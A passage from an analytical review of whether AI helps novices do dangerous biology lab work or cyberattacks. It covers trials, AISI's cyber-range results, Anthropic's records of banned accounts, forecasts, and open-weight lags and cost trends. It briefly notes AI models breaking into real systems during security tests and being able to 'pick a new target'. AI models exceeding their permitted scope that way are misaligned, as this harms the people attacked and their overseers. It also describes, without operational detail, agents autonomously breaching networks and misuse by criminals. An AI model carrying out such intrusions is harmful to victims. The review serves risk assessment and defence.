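*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, and the other five had only the internet.

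On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, and one of the five without it did. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. A chemical test then found the intended product in samples from three people with AI and two without it.

Experts also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another question to the AI. This let the researchers watch people attempt more of the procedure, but the success rates therefore don't measure what beginners could do without expert help. The help also probably reduced the difference between the groups, because the internet group could get advice from a person when it needed to.

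The researchers did not expect a firm answer from ten people, and their observations were more useful than the scores. In early sessions, they gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera and talk. The volunteers found it distracting, although the researchers had thought beginners would prefer it to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers did not see this error with o1, but some participants complained that its long answers slowed the work.

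*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that confident mistakes like this do more damage in a laboratory than on a test because they can waste hours and tempt a beginner into unsafe improvisation. The DNA task in the larger trial fits this point, since a wrong choice at the computer could ruin days of careful bench work.

### How hard should the task be?

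The two trials had opposite problems with difficulty. At Los Alamos, most people in the internet group eventually succeeded, which left little room for AI to improve on their results. The researchers there recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without AI. The full sequence in Cambridge was close to that kind of task, but so few people in either group finished it that the researchers learned very little from the main comparison. A very hard task works well only if AI makes a big difference or the trial has many more participants.

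The Los Alamos team suggests dividing the task into parts and letting people attempt each part even if they failed the one before. Everyone then gets to try the later parts, and researchers can see which parts AI helps with. Hong and colleagues partly did this by letting participants work on several tasks at once, but participants still had to succeed with the cells before trying to produce the virus.

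The Los Alamos team goes further and argues that such trials should not aim for statistical significance. They think people vary too much, and that researchers learn more from detailed records of how participants use AI and where they go wrong. The reanalysis of the Cambridge trial supports the second claim, because the notebooks and conversations revealed errors that the scores had hidden. But researchers cannot tell from records alone whether AI made people more successful, because someone who follows bad advice might have gone wrong without it too. To find out, they need a comparison group, and a large one if the effect is modest.

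### What Righetti learned

Righetti, who helped lead the Cambridge trial, drew five practical lessons from it in a post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The first is that thorough trials are too slow for companies' release schedules. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, and four new leading models came out while the trial ran. Righetti therefore suggests a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do.

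This would work only for releases that a company can change later. If a trial shows that a model behind a website is too helpful, the company can tighten its safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so trial results that arrive six months later would be too late. Righetti also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since good filters take months to build.

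The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two written tests, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Righetti says the main barrier to running more trials is finding people who can organise them. This one took four people more than a year, and Righetti thinks the field needs permanent teams that can repeat such trials faster.

Righetti also cautions that a trial can overestimate or underestimate the real danger. It may underestimate AI if participants are slow to learn how to use it, or if someone later builds better tools around the same model. The Cambridge participants had 156 hours each and could not study at home. A determined person might spend far longer, and a real project might involve several people with different skills.

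The trial was also easier than real life in other ways. Besides supplying the laboratory and materials, Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks. Participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project or hide what they were doing, both of which Aum Shinrikyo had to do. A novice who succeeded in the trial would therefore have shown useful laboratory skills but would still have been far from making a weapon.

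### Newer models and trained people

No randomised bench trial published yet has tested AI models released in 2026, and none has included trained participants. The best laboratory trial used models now more than a year old, and it cannot show whether experts gain more from AI at the bench than novices do. Some of the written trials suggest that experts might, though an expert who already knows a procedure may have little to gain.

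Righetti thinks trials with experts are necessary but much harder to run. There are fewer experts to recruit, and researchers would need to judge success at original work instead of at a standard procedure with a known result. They would also have to be more careful about what the experiment might create.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested more than 30 leading AI systems, published more worrying results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. According to Transformer's article on the report, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The article adds that AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

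The first of these results is about writing a plan, and other trials have also found that AI helps a lot with that. The second is more relevant to the question, but novices who succeed with AI might have succeeded without it. Five people in the Cambridge trial finished the core sequence with only the internet. AISI's results are a good reason to treat the Cambridge trial's estimate of modest uplift as provisional, but they do not show that it was wrong.

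The nearest evidence on trained scientists comes from observing their ordinary work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This fits the pattern among novices, but a controlled trial could give a different answer.

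OpenAI has at least tested its newest models on tasks closer to bench work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 routine tasks in which an AI must interpret raw experimental data, such as results from failed experiments and unclear images. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but still has weaknesses. An AI that can tell why an experiment failed could help a beginner more than one that only writes instructions. But no people took part in this test, so it cannot show whether a novice would give the AI the right image or successfully carry out the correction.

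## Cyberattack tests and records of misuse

Breaking into a computer network takes no manual skill, so an AI that can type commands can attempt the whole job. Researchers can test it with nobody helping or opposing it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that in every run that finished, two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

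### Twelve runs out of twelve

The network, called Zero Energy, imitates the systems of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. In earlier test networks, AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find. In Zero Energy it planted none, and the models were given a goal and had to work out how to reach it.

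Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Both successful models cost $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper because it worked faster.

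AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do. The network had automated protections but no security staff. GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for 15 hours, and a real company's staff would have had that time to notice it. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.

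Zero Energy was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network has fewer ways in but is easier to search. AISI thinks the models could do more than this test shows, for instance with a bigger budget or a person guiding them.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its completed runs on Zero Energy, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate there were below about 78%. That result is reliable for Zero Energy, but it covers only one network, and results on a different set of tests were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges involving real software and hardware, 39% of hard ones and none of the hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges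 and 17% of the hard ones, which suggests that the difficulty grades, at least below the top one, did not match how difficult the challenges were for that model.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to succeed on any of AISI's simulated networks, completing an earlier test that involved attacking a small, weakly defended company network. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the much better defended network in November.

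### A gun still needs a shooter

Someone had to carry, load and aim a musket, and an undrilled man did these things badly. In an unaided AI run, by contrast, the user only states a goal, and the AI makes the plan, does the work and recovers from its own mistakes. A novice and a security professional who give the same instruction get the same 15 hours of work. An untrained user can therefore achieve at least what the AI can do alone, and a professional has an advantage only if stepping in improves the result. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so its test cannot show how large that improvement would be.

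Hiring a mercenary may be a closer comparison than buying a gun. An Italian city could hire foreign soldiers without knowing how to fight, as long as it had money, a purpose and soldiers who would take the job. Criminals could already hire hackers in much the same way. An AI that does the work makes that skill much cheaper, and the buyer no longer has to find a skilled person who is willing to break the law.

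Mercenaries were also notorious for doing things their employers had not wanted. AI has a milder version of this problem because, unlike a musket, it can pick a new target. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means.

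Even so, an attacker first has to find a model that will cooperate, then choose a victim, pay for the computing and use the break-in for profit or damage. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, according to Thesis9, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

Developers cannot enforce such restrictions on open-weight models. In AISI's internal cyber evaluations, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025, and the institute has since measured a smaller gap. It cautions that the gap does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability. If they do, novices will be able to use them without getting past anyone's safeguards.

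### What happened when people used the AI

The best trial of people doing cyber tasks found that AI had a much smaller effect than tests of AI alone suggest. AISI commissioned the trial, and RAND ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants stood in for lower-skilled attackers and came from several tiers of skill. Half had AI, and both groups tried challenges that involved attacking networks and operating systems or finding weaknesses in software.

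In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a follow-up also published by RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that the uplift was not statistically significant. Participants generally struggled even with AI and almost never solved the harder challenges.

As in the Cambridge laboratory trial, this result does not show that AI made no difference. If 20% of people without AI succeed at one of the easier challenges, a trial with about 78 people in each group has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% with AI, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. The chances are even lower within a single skill tier. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though it would probably have detected a very large one on the easier tasks.

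Sperisen and colleagues then compared people's performance with that of AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions instead of only giving advice. They concluded that the AI available by April 2026 made offensive cyber abilities much more widely accessible than 2025's language models had, even to people without special expertise.

The two RAND studies are compatible if the participants limited what the AI could achieve. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology trial also often did worse than the models they were using. A person can make mistakes in understanding advice, judging it or acting on it, and an agent removes most of those chances for error. But comparing agents with people does not show how well a novice directing an agent would do. The novice might choose a bad goal or stop the agent too early.

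Results from a large hacking competition, however, suggest that AI widened the expertise gap. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, ran a three-day event called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams working with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge, and that the teams with AI completed significantly more. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the gains went mainly to experienced teams, while less-skilled teams had weaker results.

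NeuroGrid was far larger than RAND's trial, but its teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. Teams that entered with AI agents may have been unusually good, unusually interested in AI, or different from the human-only teams in other ways. The results also came out in March 2026, before the agents that changed RAND's assessment. Setting up an agent well took some skill at the time, which would have favoured experienced teams. That advantage should shrink as agents need less setup.

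Smaller studies have looked more closely at how people work with these tools. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one person with no experience of testing networks for weaknesses who used an AI agent in hacking competitions. It concluded that the agent made getting started easier, largely by structuring the work. Because there was only one learner and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the progress came from the AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) warns that people who delegate too much to AI can waste time on conclusions the model has made up. That was a reasonable worry about the models of early 2026, but it matters less as AI gets better at completing the task alone.

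### The 832 banned accounts

Unlike trials, which measure what volunteers can do when researchers ask them, records of misuse show what people attempt for their own reasons, but they cover only people whom a company has caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and found 13,873 matches.

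Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Two-thirds of them, 560 accounts, used it to write malicious software. Only 54 used it to move around inside a network that somebody had already broken into, a later and harder stage of an attack. During the year, use shifted somewhat from getting into networks to working inside them.

Skill made surprisingly little difference to how many techniques people used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled actors used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues think that using 16 techniques might have been a sign of a mature, well-resourced operation five years earlier.

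This looks like levelling, but it is hard to be sure. The study has no figures for the same people without AI, so it can't show whether the gap used to be bigger. The count covers what people used Claude for, which may differ from what they could do. An expert has no reason to ask about things they already know how to do, while a beginner has to ask about everything, so the two could have similar records with Claude even if the expert were far more capable. Anthropic also judged people's skill partly from their activity on its own products, where a beginner with good help may look like an expert.

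Neither count shows how many of the attacks worked. A beginner could try 16 techniques and fail at all of them.

### How the risk ratings work

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up three things: how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

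Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so that one missing part does not reduce the whole score to zero. Their example is an inexperienced user who produces dangerous software by accident. Multiplication would give this user a score of zero for lack of bad intent, but a company would still want to know what its model had done. Addition is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate, but it makes the score a poor estimate of danger to the public, because a real attack usually needs all the parts at once. They say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

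The rise from 33% to 56% could mean that attackers were getting more out of AI. Guru and colleagues think so, and the shift towards work inside networks supports their view. They also acknowledge that Anthropic may simply have become better at detecting threats.

A change in which accounts entered the study could have had the same effect. The 832 accounts were only some of those Anthropic banned, chosen because there was enough detail about what they had done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first half of the year supplies 100 low-risk accounts and 50 riskier ones, so 33% are riskier. If the second half again supplies 50 riskier accounts but only 39 low-risk ones with enough detail, the share rises to 56% with no increase in the number of riskier accounts. There is no sign that this happened, but the percentages alone cannot rule it out.

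The choice of accounts probably affects the comparison between skilled and unskilled people too. Skilled attackers may be better at avoiding detection, and beginners who give up after one refusal leave too little to analyse. Attackers who use open-weight models or another company's AI are missing. Anthropic designed the ratings, applied them to its own customers and used the results to improve its safeguards. It knows more than outsiders about what these people did, but they can't check the scores against the original conversations.

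### Orchestration in place of skill

Guru and colleagues conclude that the line between low-risk and high-risk actors "is no longer technical skill but orchestration". They use "orchestration" to mean building software around a model that lets the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human input.

The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques was similar, at 0.27. The study therefore provides reasonable evidence that these two familiar signs are little help to investigators in identifying who scores highly.

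The evidence that orchestration matters instead is thinner. It comes largely from one espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, which received the maximum score of 100. The people behind it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, but they had built a system in which Claude did most of the work, with human input at only a few key moments. Anthropic describes the operation as state-sponsored, and the people who built the system were presumably skilled at such work, so the case is poor evidence that skill has become unimportant.

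Like drill, orchestration arranges cheap, widely available weapons so that they work together. Soldiers could not learn drill from a book alone, but once somebody publishes good software for orchestrating AI, a stranger can download it and use it the same day.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this has begun to happen. Publicly available programs now reproduce much of what the espionage group built, and Anthropic found the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated. If that is right, orchestration was a bottleneck for less than a year.

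### Who was in the September report

The September report describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They related to cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of AI models. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical of misuse. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model, involved Anthropic's strongest models.

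Anthropic's main conclusion about cyberattacks is that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The company cites a politically motivated hacker, several separate criminals and a state espionage operator. Each kept up a campaign against many victims, which a year earlier would have taken a team of skilled people.

Several of these attackers were not novices. Anthropic thinks the espionage operator's activity is consistent with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian state. The operator had custom tools and targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and AI automated much of the work. Other attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large data thefts. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents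 doing nearly all the work. Another carelessly left some of his systems exposed, though he was also running a large automated operation.

Anthropic says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals. This claim is about labour and could be true even if AI did nothing for beginners. If one experienced criminal can now do the work of ten, individuals will carry out operations that used to need a team, but they may be just as skilled as the team's members were. The cases are good evidence that AI lets capable attackers do more, but much weaker evidence that it turns untrained people into capable attackers.

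Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for the speed, scale and depth that AI added to an operation, which is difficult to judge. There is no comparable group of attackers working without AI, so investigators have to estimate what the same people would have managed without it.

The cases outside computing also did not involve the untrained individuals Amodei worries about. The weapons cases involved organised groups, and all five biology cases involved researchers whose purpose Anthropic could not determine. The researchers may have been doing legitimate work, but if any of them meant harm, they would count against Schneier's idea that professional training filters out bad intentions. Either way, they were more like the trained biologists in Anthropic's own trials than the beginners in Cambridge.

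When Anthropic looked for its most serious cases in biology and weapons, it found people who already had training or the backing of an organisation. Novices may be trying too, but a report on the most notable cases will tend to leave out somebody who asks a few crude questions, gets refusals and leaves. The safeguards may also have stopped beginners early while more capable users found ways to continue. We would expect these findings if AI still multiplies existing abilities in these fields more than it replaces them, but a handful of cases from one company cannot settle whether it does.

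### Too many targets and too little time

The security writer Adrian Sanabria (2026) argues instead in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that cybercrime was held back because there have long been more easy targets than attackers with the time to exploit them. A "script kiddy" is an unskilled hacker who relies on other people's tools.

Sanabria's example is the 2016 theft of data from Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to check a list of leaked logins and ended up with more than 100,000 that worked. They ranked the companies by popularity, and Uber came first. By the time they were arrested, they had used only one other set of logins, and he puts the unused share at 99.997%. At one login a day, using them all would have taken more than 270 years.

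If time was what limited criminals, AI can increase harm without making anyone more skilled, because it lets the same criminals work on many victims at once. To separate this effect from the effect of better skills, suppose 1,000 skilled criminals and 10,000 novices each attempt ten attacks a year. The skilled criminals succeed half the time and the novices 1% of the time.

| | Successful attacks by skilled criminals | Successful attacks by novices | Novices' share |
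|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5,000 | 1,000 | 17% |
| AI allows ten times as many attempts | 50,000 | 10,000 | 17% |
| AI raises novices' success rate to 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| AI does both | 50,000 | 100,000 | 67% |

Saving time multiplies the total by ten but leaves the novices' share unchanged. Raising the novices' skill makes them responsible for most of the attacks, but the total only rises from 6,000 to 15,000. In this example, the tool that saves time does four times as much damage as the one that raises skill, even though it doesn't narrow the gap between novices and experts. The gunpowder comparison draws attention to the third row, but Sanabria's argument suggests the second may matter more.

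The Uber case only partly supports him. The criminals did lack a skill, since they had to hire a programmer. The police, not a lack of time, finally stopped them. The unused logins were also probably worth less than the ones they tried, because they chose to try the most popular companies first.

Sanabria also thinks skill mattered, but as his title suggests, he believes AI has now made hacking possible for people who know nothing about it. He cites research by the consultancy NorForge on criminals who were using an open-source AI agent. The criminals had forgotten to secure their control panels, so the researchers could read their instructions. Some were only two words long and named the kind of thing the criminals wanted to steal, which the agent then found.

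This is probably the best evidence that unskilled people are already succeeding at real attacks. It comes from criminals whose carelessness exposed them, so it is a poor guide to how common such criminals are. Their victims had also made very basic security mistakes. The agent still failed about 90% of the time. Attempts cost an average of $4.17 per target, or about $50 per success.

A 90% failure rate hardly matters in a cyberattack when each attempt costs about $4 and the attacker does not have to be there. The agent finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked and can move on to the next company. The same failure rate would be ruinous in a laboratory, where one wrong choice can waste days of work. Novices in Cambridge had to obtain each result by hand, and a real weapons project would also have to find its materials. Cyberattacks on badly defended targets have neither obstacle, so better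 AI can lead to more successful attacks by beginners much more directly than it can in biology.

Cyberattacks had not risen sharply by September 2026, though they ought to have if AI had relieved shortages of both time and skill. Martin reports that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since the summer, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, and the strongest models had safeguards that their developers were tightening. Criminals still have to turn stolen data into money and avoid arrest, and AI may help less with those tasks.

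*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, argued in September that attacks using AI would probably increase because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

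## Forecasts and the speed of change

Before the results of the Cambridge bench trial were in, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 77 people to guess them. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. As Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most of them expected novices to do better than they did and AI to help more. These are the median predictions for the share of novices who would finish all three core tasks:

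| | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' predicted success rates were the least accurate, but they also predicted the smallest relative effect from AI, which was closest to the trial's result. The trial's wide confidence interval includes every ratio in the table, so the result is clearer evidence against the predicted success rates than against the predicted uplift.

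The superforecasters' lead over the experts is also uncertain, since none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. In an earlier tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

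### From novices' skill to outbreaks

Survey respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues counted 26 forecasters who lowered their estimates, 30 who made no change and nine who raised theirs, although they write in their summary that most lowered them slightly. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

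The forecasters also considered what they would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a bigger effect. If 25% of the AI group finished and only 5% of the internet group did, a fivefold uplift, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, which Parry and colleagues describe as a twofold increase. If half of the participants finished, it would be 1.3%. These medians lie close to a straight line:

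risk ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × s

Here s is the percentage of novices who finish. The line gives risks of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2% for success rates of 5%, 25% and 50%. On this reading, two-thirds of the original 0.3% does not depend on novices' skill. Raising the success rate from 5% to 25% multiplies the other third by five, which adds only 0.4 percentage points. The formula is only an illustration, because the forecasters did not divide up the risk this way and the medians are rounded.

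There are good reasons for a large fixed part. The survey's definition of "human-caused" includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, where the people at fault would usually be trained. Governments and experts who want to cause an outbreak don't depend on novices becoming more skilled. A novice with the skill would still need equipment, materials and the intent to cause an outbreak. Most respondents thought success in the trial would correlate closely with success at a longer and more complete virology project, so they accepted the trial as a measure of skill but doubted that skill alone would lead to an outbreak.

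After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with AI would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The forecasters did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their predictions could easily be too low, since AI has improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found a steeper link between AI and risk. Its median expert put the yearly risk of a similar epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This fivefold increase in risk is odd, because in the later survey a fivefold gain in lab work only doubled the risk. The surveys had different respondents and scenarios, which may explain the difference, but the discrepancy is a reason not to take either multiplier literally.

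### Why agreement is not accuracy

A survey like this is most useful for learning which evidence people's opinions depend on. The forecasters said in advance how they would react to different results, so if a later trial finds a large uplift, readers can see who changes their mind.

The risk figures are almost impossible to check. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, there is a 74% chance that a century will pass without such an outbreak, and at 0.2% the chance is 82%. If no such outbreak happens in 2028, we will still have almost no evidence about which figure is right.

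Forecasts in the second round were much closer together, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus. But by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result, and only the result was new evidence about novices. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%. They learn that the median is 0.3%, and each moves halfway towards it. Their answers now range from about 0.16% to 1.65%, although none of them has learned anything about disease. If the true figure was 1%, the one person who had it right has moved to 0.65%.

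Other people's forecasts can be informative, because a colleague may know something you don't. But the survey cannot distinguish learning from colleagues from imitating them, or from the effect of losing the 12 people who did not answer the second time.

### Three clocks

Forecasts of harm also depend on how fast AI abilities spread, and arguments about speed often mix up three dates. An ability first exists when some model has it, usually inside a company. Access becomes general when anyone can get the ability and no developer can refuse them. Harm begins when people use it to hurt others.

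AI's cyber ability is growing quickly. AISI measures it by how long the tasks AI can complete would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

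People can use an AI model to cause harm before comparable models are available to download. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude itself, not a similar model it had downloaded. Safeguards on a company's model make misuse harder, but they don't always prevent it.

### How long access takes

The usual measure of the access clock is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better on this index than the best open-weight model available that day. The average lag was four months.

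The "not clearly better" rule favors open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The gap averaged 8 points, and leading models gain 14 points a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which also puts the lag at roughly seven months.

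For computer security, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model to a closed model with similar results and counts the months between their releases. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, made similar matches for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate Epoch estimate for cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private.

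| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 |

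The private tests probably give the more accurate figure, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Epoch's general estimate may also be too low, because companies sometimes don't release their best models. About half a year is a fair estimate of the lag for most purposes, though it may be longer on unfamiliar work.

All of these estimates are based on past data. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and if the lag AISI estimated held, open-weight models would match it between March and June 2027. But the open-weight models AISI tested had only caught up with closed models from before the big jump in cyber ability in April 2026.

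The largest downloadable models also need expensive hardware to run, which most people would have to rent. But in August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year or less.

### How fast the cost falls

An ability that costs thousands of dollars to use is not available to everyone, so when people gain access also depends on price. In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) fixed a test score and tracked the lowest cost of reaching it over time. Across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, that cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year.

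In the best-known example, the price of AI fell much faster than average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored 75% on a hard science exam. The price per question fell more than 700-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents in January 2025 to a small fraction of a cent. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months, so the example is a poor guide to the trend.

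Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a regression instead. Simplified, it is:

ln(price) = a + b × score + c × t

The price is the cost of running a whole test, the score is on a scale that stretches out results near 0% and 100%, and t is the date in years. The coefficient c measures how the price of a given score changes over time. A value of −1.61 means a fivefold fall each year, and −2.30 means a tenfold fall. The estimates for the most cost-effective models were between these two values. Over the same period, running the newest and best models became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because they were bigger and did more reasoning. New abilities therefore tend to reach people with money first.

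Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell far more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's index covers the posted prices of models across the whole market, adjusted for quality, rather than only the cheapest model that reaches a given score. It also measures the price per token (a small piece of text), which can stay level even when a new model needs fewer tokens for the same job. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task as well, but had too little data to tell whether it had fallen.

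The estimates based on the cheapest models are more relevant to misuse, since an attacker has no reason to pay the market average. But they may exaggerate what those models can do. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on tests and seem more brittle in general.

Cost may hardly matter any more for some cyberattacks. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long run by Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated company network. It estimates that a run by GLM-5.2, which got about as far as the slightly older Opus 4.5, would cost $46. That difference probably wouldn't change whether someone attacks a single company, but further price falls matter more to criminals who want to try thousands.

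### Which comparisons with firearms are fair

The half-year figure is not comparable to the 32 years Japan took to get from its first matchlocks to massed gunfire. The Japanese figure measures how long harm took to arrive, since it ends with armies using guns on a large scale. Nobody can give the matching figure for AI, because large-scale harm by people who could not have done it otherwise has not clearly begun. The three centuries from Frankfurt's crude handguns to the end of the French pikeman are an even worse comparison, because gunmakers spent much of that time improving the weapon.

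The open-weight lag is better compared with the time Japanese smiths took to copy Portuguese guns, which was fairly short. The bigger difference is how fast copies could spread afterwards. Smiths still had to make each gun by hand, while a million people can download a finished model in a week.

Prices are easier to compare, because both Hoffman's figures for guns and Roodman's for AI try to hold quality constant. The cost of an English pistol relative to its inputs took almost 90 years to halve. At a decline of 47% a quarter, the cost of achieving a given test score with AI halves in a little over three months. But a pistol was a complete weapon, while an AI's answer may be only a small part of what an attacker needs. The comparison works better for cyberattacks, where computing can be most of the expense, than for biology.

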